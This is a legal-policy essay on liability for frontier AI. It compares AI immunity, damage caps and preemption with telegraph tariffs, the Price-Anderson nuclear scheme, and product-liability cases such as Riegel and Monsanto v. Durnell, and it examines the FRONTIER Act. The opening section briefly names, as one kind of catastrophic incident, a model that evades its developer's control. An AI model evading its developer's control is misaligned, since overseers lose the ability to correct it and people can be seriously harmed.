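The PREP Act takes effect when the Secretary names a disease and a list of products, so anyone can look up what it covers. Section 5(q) instead depends on the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which begins "a foreseeable and material risk". The risk must be that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack,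 or a model that evades its developer's control.

The bill limits "catastrophic risk" to foreseeable dangers. That makes sense in the parts that tell developers what to do, because nobody can plan for a danger that no one could have anticipated. In the immunity clause, it has the odd effect of protecting an IVO that is to blame for missing a foreseeable danger, but not one that missed a danger nobody could have foreseen.

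In practice, ordinary negligence law would protect the IVO in most of the second group of cases, because a victim who sues for negligence has to show that the harm was foreseeable. But that proof would trigger the immunity, and without it the claim would fail on the merits. Whether the immunity covers unforeseen disasters would therefore matter mainly if a state made auditors strictly liable, assuming the bill's separate section on state laws allowed that.

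The word "foreseeable" would still cause trouble for IVOs early in a lawsuit, when immunity from suit is supposed to help them most. To get a case dismissed, an IVO would have to argue that the disaster was foreseeable, which is what the victims themselves allege, and it would have to do so while the Commerce Department decided whether to revoke its license. Foreseeability is also usually a question for a jury. The bill does not say whether the danger had to be foreseeable to the developer, the IVO or experts generally, or whether this depends on what they knew when the model was trained, assessed or released. A judge could not easily settle these questions from the complaint alone, and might let the parties exchange documents before ruling.

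The size threshold creates a similar problem. If a model that could have killed thousands of people is stopped after killing twelve, it is unclear whether a catastrophic risk has "materialized". If it has not, the IVO could be sued for ordinary negligence over the smaller disaster but not over the larger one.

Congress could avoid most of this by giving the immunity clause its own definition. The clause could protect an IVO from claims over the specific dangers its report examined, regardless of foreseeability or the number of victims. A judge could then read the report and decide at the start of a case whether the claim is barred. IVOs would be tempted to list every danger they could think of, so the clause should cover a danger only if the report describes the test the IVO ran for it and the result.

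## Limiting how much is owed: telegraph, telephone and nuclear power

A legislature can allow every lawsuit and still protect defendants by limiting damages. The 1851 shipping Act tied its limit to the value of the ship. Telegraph companies tied theirs to the price of a message, and the nuclear industry's limit depends on how much insurance its members can raise. Several proposals for frontier AI copy the nuclear design because its limit comes with a fund for victims.

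### From a printed form to a federal rule

On June 16, 1887, Frank Primrose, a Philadelphia wool dealer, paid $1.15 to send his agent in Kansas a telegram in a private code. "Bay" meant that Primrose had bought wool, and "buy" was an order to buy it. The two words differ by one dot in Morse code. A Kansas operator wrote down "buy", the agent bought about 300,000 pounds, and Primrose lost more than $20,000.

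Primrose could recover only the price of his message. Western Union's printed form limited its liability to that amount unless the sender paid an extra half of the price to have the message telegraphed back for checking. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the limit in *Primrose v. Western Union Telegraph* (1894). Justice Horace Gray reasoned that the company could fairly let senders choose whether to pay for the check, because only they know what a message is worth and comparing the copy with the original is how one catches mistakes.

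Primrose could have had the message repeated for about 58 cents more, which would probably have exposed the error. If it hadn't, the form would still have limited his claim to fifty times the charge, or less than $90. Full protection required insurance from Western Union, which cost 2 percent of the amount at risk for long distances, or about $400 for a loss like his.

State courts disagreed about these limits. Maine's highest court refused to enforce them because, it reasoned, a company serving the public should not be able to contract out of liability for its own carelessness. In 1910 Congress brought telegraph and telephone companies under the Interstate Commerce Act, the railroad law that required equal rates for equal service. The amendment allowed companies to charge different rates for "repeated" and "unrepeated" messages but did not mention liability. The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless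 held in *Postal Telegraph-Cable Company v. Warren-Godwin Lumber Company* (1919) that states could no longer decide whether the limits were valid.

Two years later, in *Western Union Telegraph Company v. Esteve Brothers & Company* (1921), the U.S. Supreme Court applied a limit to a customer who had never seen it. Esteve Brothers, a cotton firm, had cabled an order from Barcelona to New Orleans to sell 200 bales. Western Union delivered an order to sell 2,000, and the mistake cost the firm $31,095. The firm had not used a Western Union form and did not know about the company's tariff, its published schedule of prices and terms. Justice Louis Brandeis held that the firm could recover only $4.65, Western Union's share of the charge. The limit was part of the rate, and Western Union could not waive it for one customer because it had to treat customers equally. Under this rule, which lawyers call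 the filed-rate doctrine, a customer gets what the tariff provides, regardless of what the customer knew or the company promised.

A term that a company had printed on its own forms became federal law, although Congress had never voted on it. There is some evidence that Congress accepted the basic limit, because it wrote the repeated and unrepeated classes into the statute sixteen years after *Primrose* upheld the limit that went with them. Nothing in the statute shows that Congress wanted to bind people who had no chance to choose, but Brandeis could point to the rule of equal treatment, so the claim that the Court departed from what Congress wanted is unproven. His opinion left one remedy, asking the Interstate Commerce Commission to strike down an unreasonable limit. The commission raised the limit for unrepeated telegrams to $500 in 1921, still less than 2 percent of what Esteve Brothers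 had lost.

### Telephone companies and the end of tariffs

The same doctrine applied to telephone companies, and it continued to apply after Congress moved them to the Communications Act of 1934. If a line failed, their tariffs commonly limited the customer to a refund for the time without service. The doctrine also blocked claims over broken promises, including one by a small company in Oregon.

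Central Office Telephone bought long-distance service from AT&T in bulk and resold it to smaller customers. An AT&T sales representative predicted that new locations would be connected within 30 days. Orders ran late, and AT&T's bills gave Central Office's customers the whole bulk discount instead of the half that Central Office had chosen to pass on. A jury found willful misconduct and awarded $13 million, which the trial judge cut to $1.154 million. The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the remaining award in *American Telephone and Telegraph Company v. Central Office Telephone, Inc.* (1998). Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned for the Court that faster connections or better billing at the standard price would amount to a discount, and the Act forbade discounts outside the tariff.

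Two clauses that seemed to favor the customer did not help Central Office. AT&T's tariff did not limit liability for willful misconduct, but Scalia read that clause as lifting only the limits that the tariff imposed, whereas the bar on Central Office's claim came from the statute. Scalia also held that the Communications Act's savings clause, which preserved existing legal remedies, could not preserve a claim that conflicted with the tariff, because "the act cannot be held to destroy itself", a phrase he quoted from a 1907 railroad case. Central Office might have sued under the Act's ban on unreasonable discrimination, but it asked to add that claim long after the deadline.

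A drafter of AI law should therefore be careful with any rule that makes developers file their terms of service with an agency and apply them equally to everyone. A court could treat a liability limit in those terms as federal law, and a general savings clause might not help the customer.

By 1998 tariffs were already being phased out. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had tried to let smaller long-distance companies stop filing them, but in 1994 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the FCC's power to "modify" the filing requirement did not extend that far. Congress gave the FCC the missing power in 1996, and by 2001 the agency had made long-distance companies withdraw most of their domestic tariffs.

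Contracts replaced tariffs. AT&T mailed its customers new terms with liability limits and an arbitration clause that banned class actions, and treated continued use of the service as acceptance. Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether customers could challenge these terms under state contract law. The Seventh Circuit held in *Boomer v. AT&T* (2002) that federal law still blocked such challenges, while the Ninth Circuit allowed them in *Ting v. AT&T* (2003) and refused to enforce the class-action ban. In 2011 the Supreme Court upheld such bans under a federal arbitration statute in a case against AT&T's mobile business. Customers in at least some states could again challenge unfair terms, but most had to do so individually before an arbitrator.

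### Emergency calls and protection by reference

The end of tariffs caused a problem for emergency calls. State statutes, court rulings or tariffs had long protected local telephone companies from most suits over failed 911 calls. Mobile companies did not file tariffs, and many states had no statute that covered them. In 1999 Congress gave them protection in each state "not less than" that of the local telephone company, whatever the source of that protection. Congress extended the rule to internet telephone services in 2008.

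The clause ties a mobile company's protection to what the state gives its telephone company. If a state makes its telephone company answer only for gross negligence when a 911 call fails, someone suing a mobile company there must prove gross negligence too. Congress therefore did not have to choose a level of protection, and the clause treated old and new services alike. But because the federal statute does not specify the level, a lawyer must look up the state's rule for telephone companies, which may be in a tariff that the state no longer requires. The clause does not specify whether the mobile company keeps the old protection in that case or loses it along with the telephone company. A bill that gave AI agents at least as much protection as "a human professional" would have the same defect, since the rules for professionals vary by state and change over time.

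### Price-Anderson: a limit with money behind it

In 1957 a government study estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Private insurers would cover $60 million, and neither utilities nor reactor makers wanted to bear the rest. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which limited liability for one accident to $560 million and pledged federal money for most of that amount.

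| Source of money for one accident | 1957 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance bought by the plant's owner | $60 million | $500 million |
| Payments by the owners of all large reactors after the accident | None | About $15.8 billion |
| Federal indemnity | $500 million | None for large reactors |
| Limit on liability | $560 million | About $16.3 billion |

The industry payments date from 1975, when Congress decided that reactor owners should gradually replace the Treasury as a source of compensation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), an accident that exhausts the $500 million of insurance triggers a charge of up to $158 million on each of 95 reactors, which a 5 percent surcharge can raise to $165.9 million. Owners pay only after such an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so a full payout would take more than six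 years.

People who want to copy the Act for AI sometimes describe its funding inaccurately. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) presents insurers, the industry and the government as three successive layers. That fits the 1957 law as amended in 1975, but federal indemnity for large reactors ended in 1982, and only reactors below 100 megawatts still have it. If damages from a large reactor exceed the limit today, Congress has to decide whether to pay more, and the Act does not specify a source for the money.

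The Act has worked well in past accidents. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half of the insurance then available. No accident's costs have exceeded the insurance layer, so nobody knows how readily reactor owners would pay for a rival's accident.

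Supporters say the Act provides a secure source of compensation at little cost to taxpayers, while critics call the limit a subsidy because owners pay for less insurance than the risk requires. In 2024 Congress extended the authority to cover new reactors by forty years, to the end of 2065. Reactors that already have coverage keep it for as long as they operate.

### What courts did with the nuclear limit

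Opponents of two planned nuclear plants in the Carolinas argued that the $560 million limit violated the Constitution because it took away their right to full compensation and gave them too little in return. A trial judge agreed and added that the limit encouraged carelessness. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Warren Burger thought the Act was a fair substitute for ordinary lawsuits, partly because Congress had promised to do whatever was necessary after a larger disaster. He rejected the carelessness argument because federal regulators would still decide whether a plant was safe enough to license, and because a utility that had an accident would probably suffer the largest loss itself, since its plant would be ruined.

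The promise was weaker than Burger made it sound, because one Congress cannot force a later one to spend money. He had better reasons for expecting nuclear plant owners to take care, but they depended on licensing and the owner's stake in its own plant, which the cap did not affect and which another industry may lack.

Six years later the justices considered punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate the victim. Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst at a Kerr-McGee plutonium plant in Oklahoma, was contaminated in 1974 and died in a car crash days later. A jury awarded her estate $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. Kerr-McGee argued that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety and that a $10 million punishment was a form of regulation.

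In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled for the estate by 5 votes to 4. Price-Anderson did not cover the plant, but Justice Byron White relied on the Act's history. He reasoned that when Congress limited damages in 1957, it had assumed that injured people could sue under state law, since otherwise it would have had little reason to set a limit. White accepted that it was awkward to bar a state from setting safety rules for the plant while letting its juries punish the plant for being unsafe, but he thought Congress had been willing to tolerate that. The case settled in 1986 for $1.38 million.

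Congress changed the system in 1988, after the Three Mile Island suits had been split between state and federal courts. It turned every claim over a "nuclear incident" into a federal claim that a federal court could hear, although state law would still supply most of the rules. It also barred punitive damages where the federal government would have to pay the award. That cut back part of *Silkwood*, but it did not show that the justices had misread what the earlier Congress intended.

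Much under the 1988 law depends on the definition of a nuclear incident, which the Act limits to an occurrence that causes injury, property damage or loss of use of property through the hazardous properties of nuclear material. In 1990, homeowners near Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant outside Denver, sued its operators, Dow and Rockwell, because plutonium had drifted onto their land. They won a judgment in *Cook v. Rockwell* that reached $926 million with interest. The Tenth Circuit overturned it in 2010 because the trial court had not required the jury to find that the plutonium had damaged the land or stopped anyone from using it.

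The homeowners gave up trying to prove a nuclear incident and relied on ordinary nuisance law. The companies replied that the Act barred those claims too. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on the Tenth Circuit, rejected this in 2015. He reasoned that Congress had regulated suits over nuclear incidents and that nothing in the text barred suits over lesser harms. The strict definition that Dow and Rockwell had won therefore left them outside the Act. They settled for $375 million in 2016, twenty-six years after the suit began. The Department of Energy had agreed to cover its contractors' liability, an arrangement it defends as cost-effective and without an adequate alternative (Department of Energy, 2023). The homeowners' wait suggests that guaranteeing payment does not make it fast when the parties dispute what happened.

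Other courts have read "nuclear incident" broadly. In *Estate of Ware v. Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania* (2017), the Third Circuit applied the Act to the case of a neuroscientist who died of brain cancer after using radiation in experiments on mice. Congress was worried about reactor accidents in 1957, and a university laboratory is a very different setting. But the definition covers "any occurrence" that meets its terms, so the ruling did not contradict anything Congress can be shown to have meant.

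### The same accident under both designs

Suppose a fault in a frontier model causes $20 billion in losses. Customers who had paid the developer $40 million lose $2 billion, and strangers, such as hospital patients and people whose bank accounts are emptied, lose the other $18 billion. The developer can pay $10 billion before going bankrupt.

A telegraph-style limit would restrict the customers to a refund. The limit comes from the terms on which customers buy the service, so it would not apply to the strangers, who could recover their full losses if they proved negligence. A nuclear-style limit would apply to everyone. The table uses the current nuclear figures, first with 95 contributors and then with five, which is closer to the number of companies at the frontier of AI.

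| Design | Who pays | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraph-style refund | The developer pays customers $40 million and strangers $9.96 billion, then goes bankrupt | $10 billion |
| Nuclear-style limit, 95 contributors | Insurers pay $500 million and the industry about $15.8 billion | About $3.7 billion |
| Nuclear-style limit, five contributors | Insurers pay $500 million and the industry about $830 million | About $18.7 billion |

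With 95 contributors, the nuclear design is clearly better for victims, whose compensation also does not depend on the developer being rich. With only five, it is worse for them than the telegraph limit, because its cap would protect most of the developer's $10 billion and the other four companies would add very little. The five would each have to pledge about $3.2 billion to match what the nuclear industry could raise. The developer that caused the accident would also pay the same share as its rivals, about $166 million on the current figures.

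The limit may also depend on whether judges treat releases from several reactors as one accident or several. The 2011 Fukushima disaster released radiation from three reactors and caused, according to media reports, more than $90 billion in damage. The Congressional Research Service puts the American limit for such a case at $47.8 billion, counting a separate round of industry payments for each reactor. If the three releases counted as one accident, the limit would be about $16.3 billion.

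Fukushima also shows that removing the limit on liability does not ensure that an operator can pay what it owes. Japanese law sets no cap on a reactor operator's liability, but it required far less insurance than the accident cost. The operator could not pay, and the government had to provide financial help.

### Copying the nuclear design for AI

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI, but accepts that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear. Cristian Trout, a researcher at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has made the most developed proposals. The company has a commercial interest in AI insurance, though Trout says it did not fund his academic work on the subject.

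Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed making developers strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developer could be sued, its liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance.

Eastland reported that existing law leaves open who pays when an agent causes harm. Exclusive liability would settle that question, and insurers would not have to cover the same accident several times over. But a bank that gave an agent access to every account and ignored the developer's warnings would owe the victims nothing. Exempting everyone else is tolerable for nuclear plants, where the operator runs the reactor and holds the license, but with AI, the business deploying the model often controls what it can access.

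Trout defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy already limits liability, so victims would be better off with compulsory insurance and a statutory cap well above what a developer can pay than with an unlimited claim against an insolvent company. Trout doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would mostly make them do less. The argument for the cap holds only if the cap is above what developers can pay. A cap built up from industry contributions, as in the nuclear law, would be far below that amount, as the five-company example shows.

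#### Who would sell the insurance

Insurers are willing to sell the nuclear industry its first $500 million of cover. The average premium for a reactor site in 2025 was about $1.5 million, or 0.3 percent of the cover. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports from conversations with insurers that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for an AI developer might cost 6 to 10 percent of the cover, at least twenty times the nuclear rate. Trout expects that no ordinary insurer would offer an AI developer much more than $500 million.

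Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies, as Trout (2026) notes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Ordinary American property and liability policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but victims of those accidents have the Price-Anderson fund, while people harmed by AI have no such fund. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four government interventions to build up a market for AI insurance.

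Trout proposes a narrow mandate that would require only the few frontier developers to buy insurance, for specified catastrophes and in amounts of around $2 billion or more. They could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Legislators would encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to force insurance companies into a joint pool if the developers did not. Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist (2026) argue in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that such a mutual would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research.

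Nuclear power provides decent evidence that this can work. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the liability insurance, employs nuclear engineers to inspect the plants and adjusts premiums based on what they find. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the utilities run, once got a utility's top executives fired by showing the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission the Institute's warnings, which had been ignored. But the warnings had force because the Commission could shut the plant down. Trout lists the constant threat of regulatory action among the conditions for this kind of self-regulation, and Congress has not created a licensing agency for frontier models.

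AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* prefers compulsory insurance to the outside verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, because an insurer that misjudges a developer has to pay. That is an advantage over an immune verifier, but an insurer loses only what it has promised to pay, so $2 billion of cover would give it little reason to care whether a disaster cost $20 billion or $200 billion.

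#### Who would pay for the largest disasters

One of three other proposals for losses beyond the insurance, described by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make rival developers share the liability that a bankrupt developer could not pay. It improves on the nuclear rule in one respect, because the developer at fault would pay first. In the $20 billion example, that developer would pay $10 billion and its rivals would pay the other $10 billion, if they could. The scheme would give companies a reason to watch one another, but a careful developer would be paying for a reckless competitor it had no power to stop.

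Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes an industry pool for frequent, smaller losses and federal reinsurance for rare, very large ones. This is nearly the reverse of the nuclear system, which uses the industry's money for rare disasters. The proposal suits an industry with few members, but it would have the Treasury cover the largest losses, a role Congress ended for nuclear power in 1982. The government would then need a way to make developers take care, such as charging them premiums or setting safety conditions.

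Gabriel Weil would start from fuller liability instead. *Your AI Breaks It?* makes Weil's case for strict liability, and a 2024 paper adds punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of a much larger one. A developer that couldn't pay for a catastrophe afterward would in effect pay for part of the risk beforehand, whenever one of these smaller accidents hurt someone. Congress would rule this out if it gave developers a federal backstop and copied the 1988 bar on punitive damages.

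Trout and Weil agree that bankruptcy weakens deterrence, and both support compulsory insurance. They disagree about what should make developers careful about harm beyond the insurance. Weil's method depends on smaller accidents happening first as a warning, so it would do nothing if the first serious failure were also the worst. Trout's depends on insurers being able to judge the danger before there have been any losses, and Trout accepts that this would be hard. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), which Weil co-wrote, suggests catastrophe bonds as a possible source of money for such cover. Investors put up the money in advance, earn interest while nothing happens and lose their stake if a defined disaster occurs.

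#### What would count as an AI incident

All of these designs except Weil's depend on defining the event that triggers payment. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" for insurance. The nuclear disputes were long even though anyone with the right equipment can detect plutonium in soil, which suggests that disputes over AI incidents could be long too. To find out whether a model caused a bank failure, investigators would have to use records held by the developer to reconstruct what the model did and what its users asked for.

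Counting incidents would be even harder. Thousands of businesses may run the same model, and one flaw could harm customers of all of them over several months. If that is one incident, a single limit applies to the whole loss. If each business's failure is a separate incident, each one may be too small to qualify as a catastrophe, and the fund may never pay. Congress could reduce the problem by treating all harm from the same flaw within a set period as one incident, and by stating that anyone whose losses fall below the threshold keeps the ordinary right to sue. Courts would still have to decide whether two failures came from the same flaw, but engineers could help them.

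## Displacing state law: what "requirement" and "regulating" turn out to cover

A liability cap reduces what an injured person can collect, but a preemption clause can leave them with no claim at all, because most American injury law is state law and federal law prevails when the two conflict. A clause that stops states from imposing a "requirement" on a product can block lawsuits, even though the members of Congress who voted for it may have been thinking only of legislatures and agencies. When a jury makes a company pay for leaving out a warning, the company can argue that the state has in effect required the warning. The Supreme Court accepted this argument for cigarettes in 1992 and later for medical devices and weedkillers. A leading bill on frontier AI also uses the word "requirement".

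### Cigarettes, peanuts and catheters

Rose Cipollone smoked for about forty years and died of lung cancer in 1984. Her family sued three cigarette companies, which invoked the federal law requiring health warnings on cigarette packs. The 1965 version barred states from requiring any "statement" about smoking and health in cigarette advertising. In 1969 Congress replaced this with a ban on any state-law "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" in advertising or promotion.

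In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), six justices agreed that the 1969 wording covered common-law duties. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of them, reasoned that having to pay damages can change a company's conduct as effectively as a regulation can. He went through the family's claims one at a time and concluded that the law barred the claim that advertisements after 1969 should have carried better warnings. It did not bar claims that the companies had lied or broken promises in their advertisements, because the duties behind those claims came from a general rule against deceit and from the companies' own promises.

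A 1969 Senate committee report suggests that Congress expected to displace less state law. The report described the aim as avoiding a chaos of conflicting state and local regulations. Stevens accepted that legislators were mainly concerned with statutes and regulations, but thought their wording went further. There is therefore some support for the claim that the Court widened the shield beyond what Congress meant, although the report does not show that anyone wanted to preserve lawsuits over advertising.

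The Court was more cautious in *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005). Texas peanut farmers had used a weedkiller whose label recommended it wherever peanuts grew, and it stunted their crops in alkaline soil. The federal pesticide law, FIFRA, forbids states to impose labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. A lower court had thrown out the farmers' claims because a verdict would push Dow to change its label. Stevens rejected that test. A requirement is "a rule of law that must be obeyed", he wrote, and a company that rewrites its label to avoid more verdicts is making a choice. Claims that the product was badly designed or tested could go ahead. So could a failure-to-warn claim, as long as the state's duty matched FIFRA's own ban on "misbranded" pesticides, which include those without necessary warnings. Lawyers call this a parallel claim, in which state law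 adds a right to damages for violating the federal standard.

Three years later the Court applied a similar clause to medical devices. A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart surgery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reviewed the catheter's design and label before approving it for sale, and its manufacturer, Medtronic, could not change either without permission. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), eight justices held that the approval set federal requirements and that New York injury law would add different ones. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Court that a reference to a state's "requirements" includes its common-law duties unless something indicates otherwise.

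Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented alone. Congress had passed the device law in 1976 after a contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield injured thousands of women, many of whom were suing. She found it hard to believe that Congress had ended such suits without anyone mentioning it. Stevens agreed with her about the history but voted with the majority because of the text. His position is good evidence that the clause reached further than legislators in 1976 had in mind, although their silence does not prove they meant to allow such suits.

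### Roundup and the approved label

John Durnell used Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly concluded that the active ingredient was unlikely to cause cancer, and had approved the label without a cancer warning. In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, decided on June 25, 2026, seven U.S. Supreme Court justices held that FIFRA barred his claim.

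By then both sides accepted that a common-law duty to warn is a state "requirement", but they disagreed about what the federal requirement was. Durnell said it was the general duty not to sell a misbranded pesticide, which Missouri's duty to warn matched. Justice Brett Kavanaugh answered that this compared the two laws at "far too high a level of generality". Once the EPA approves a label, the manufacturer has to use it until the agency approves or requires another. He therefore concluded that the federal requirement was the Roundup label itself, and that a verdict requiring a cancer warning differed from it. He relied on *Riegel* because it interpreted a nearly identical clause.

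Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, pointed out that under FIFRA, unlike the device law, registering a pesticide is no defense to an offense under the Act. An approved label can therefore still break the law. She noted that in 1999 the EPA approved a Roundup label that did not warn that the product could leak, and then penalized Monsanto for selling the product. She also argued that if approval settled what a label must contain, the Court in *Bates* would have had no reason to send the farmers' warning claim back to the lower courts. Kavanaugh replied that *Bates* concerned whether a product worked, which the EPA had not reviewed, whereas the EPA does review safety. His distinction is sensible, but Jackson was right that the *Bates* opinion did not rest on it.

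The ruling could narrow Monsanto's liability in tens of thousands of pending cases, experts said in WPLN's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability*. Less than a month later, members of the House introduced a bill to preserve state claims that are consistent with the federal misbranding standard, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9807* (2026). The bill is in committee.

When Congress used the word "requirement" in 1969 and 1976, the Supreme Court had not yet ruled that it could include a jury's verdict. The Court has since done so several times, and if Congress uses the word in an AI bill in 2026, a judge will presume that it knew of those rulings.

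### What "unavoidable" means in the vaccine act

Congress can also end state claims without using the word "requirement". Under the 1986 vaccine act, a manufacturer is not liable for "side effects that were unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and came with proper warnings. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures after a DTP shot in 1992, when she was six months old. After the federal compensation program rejected her claim, her parents sued the manufacturer for failing to develop a safer vaccine.

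In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), Scalia and five other justices held that the act barred every claim about a vaccine's design. If a family could argue that a different design would have prevented a side effect, he reasoned, hardly any side effect would be "unavoidable" and the word would have no effect. He also noted that product liability law recognizes three kinds of defect, in manufacture, warnings and design, and that the clause mentions only the first two.

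Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, which Ginsburg joined, treated "unavoidable" as a term borrowed from tort law, much as "publisher" was in Section 230. An influential 1965 summary of tort law had discussed "unavoidably unsafe" products, and many courts let a company use that description as a defense only if it proved that no safer design existed. A House committee endorsed the principle in a 1986 report. In 1987, when Congress funded the program's start, the same committee wrote that the clause was not meant to decide which vaccines were unavoidably unsafe, and that it had rejected an amendment protecting companies that failed to develop a safer vaccine.

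Scalia gave the 1987 report no weight because Congress had already passed the clause. Justice Stephen Breyer, who joined him, read the 1986 report the other way, because in it the committee told families who could not prove bad preparation or inadequate warnings to seek compensation rather than sue. The best committee evidence therefore supports both readings, and the claim that the Court departed from Congress's intent is unproven. An AI bill that excused developers for "unavoidable" or "inherent" errors would start the same argument, because a better-trained model would avoid some of those errors and nobody could say in advance which.

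### An exception that states can write laws to fit

In firearms law, by contrast, a broad federal shield shrank because of one of its exceptions. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA) of 2005 bars most suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes others commit with their products. That exception allows a suit if the company knowingly violated a state or federal statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns and the violation helped cause the harm. The Act's examples are falsified sales records and sales to people barred from owning a gun.

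Two federal appeals courts read the exception narrowly in 2008 and 2009, refusing to apply it to general state laws on public nuisance. In *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 argued that the rifle's manufacturer had broken Connecticut's unfair trade practices statute by marketing the weapon for combat-style assaults. The Connecticut Supreme Court voted 4 to 3 to let the claim proceed. The majority reasoned that a statute is "applicable" if it can be applied to gun marketing, and that Congress could have required a statute specifically about guns if it had wanted to. The dissenters thought that the listed examples, both about gun sales, showed that Congress meant statutes specifically about guns. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the manufacturer's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022.

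State legislators noticed, and in 2021 New York passed a law that lets people sue gun companies whose sales or marketing knowingly or recklessly endanger the public. It also requires the companies to use reasonable controls. New Jersey, California, Illinois and several other states followed. These laws are plainly about gun sales and marketing, so they seem to fit even a narrow reading of the exception. In 2025 a federal appeals court refused to strike down New York's law, although one judge called it an attempt to get around the Act.

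The Supreme Court has not decided which statutes count as "applicable". In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico accused American manufacturers of helping dealers who sold guns to traffickers, which would violate federal statutes. All nine justices ruled for the manufacturers. Justice Elena Kagan relied on the Istanbul nightclub case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, and found that Mexico had alleged indifference to the dealers' crimes, not participation in them. She wrote that if a complaint like Mexico's were enough, the exception would swallow most of the rule.

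There is a moderate case that *Soto* departed from Congress's intent. In the Act's findings, Congress condemned suits that hold an industry responsible for other people's crimes, but it also chose a broad word for the exception and left the states free to pass statutes. Such an exception lets state legislatures decide how large the shield is. An AI shield that excepted violations of state safety statutes would work the same way, and developers would soon ask Congress to displace those statutes too.

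### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would displace some state law and give outside auditors immunity from suit. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Under Section 9, no state may "adopt or enforce any law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of how they handle catastrophic risks, outside audits of that work, or reporting of safety incidents to government.

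The areas match the main contents of three state laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which adds the annual audits. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, California generally allows 15 days to report an incident, while the other two allow 72 hours. California's fines reach $1 million per violation, and the others go up to $3 million for repeat violations. Section 9 would leave alone the parts of the California and Illinois laws that protect employees who report dangers, because a worker's complaint is not a disclosure "by a developer". California's SB 813, which sets up voluntary audits, would probably survive as well, because it does not oblige developers to hire an auditor.

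The word "new" could undo much of this. If it means obligations that federal law does not already impose, the Act displaces the three state laws wherever they go further than it does, and states could still enforce matching rules, as in *Bates*. If it means obligations that states create after the Act passes, all three laws survive and Section 9 blocks only later ones. The phrase "adopt or enforce" slightly favors displacing the existing laws, since a state enforces laws it already has. The bill's origin does too. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as part of the Great American AI Act framework, and a document explaining that earlier draft said the three state laws would be "federalized". But a judge who starts with the text has to give "new" some meaning, since the drafters could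 have left it out.

Section 9 also reaches beyond frontier developers. It defines an AI developer as anyone who "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" a model, even for internal use, and excludes only those who are "solely" deployers. A hospital that buys a small diagnostic model outright is therefore both a developer and a deployer. Suppose its state orders hospitals to tell the health department whenever a safety check on an AI system fails. Section 9 covers reports to any agency about incidents involving "an AI model", including a "material failure of a safety mitigation", and nothing in that passage limits it to frontier models. The hospital could argue that the order is void. The state would answer that Section 9 preserves its power to regulate how deployers use AI, but it keeps that power only if it puts no substantive obligations on developers over a model's training,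 evaluation or release. Defining "developer" by computing power, as the bill does elsewhere, would avoid the problem.

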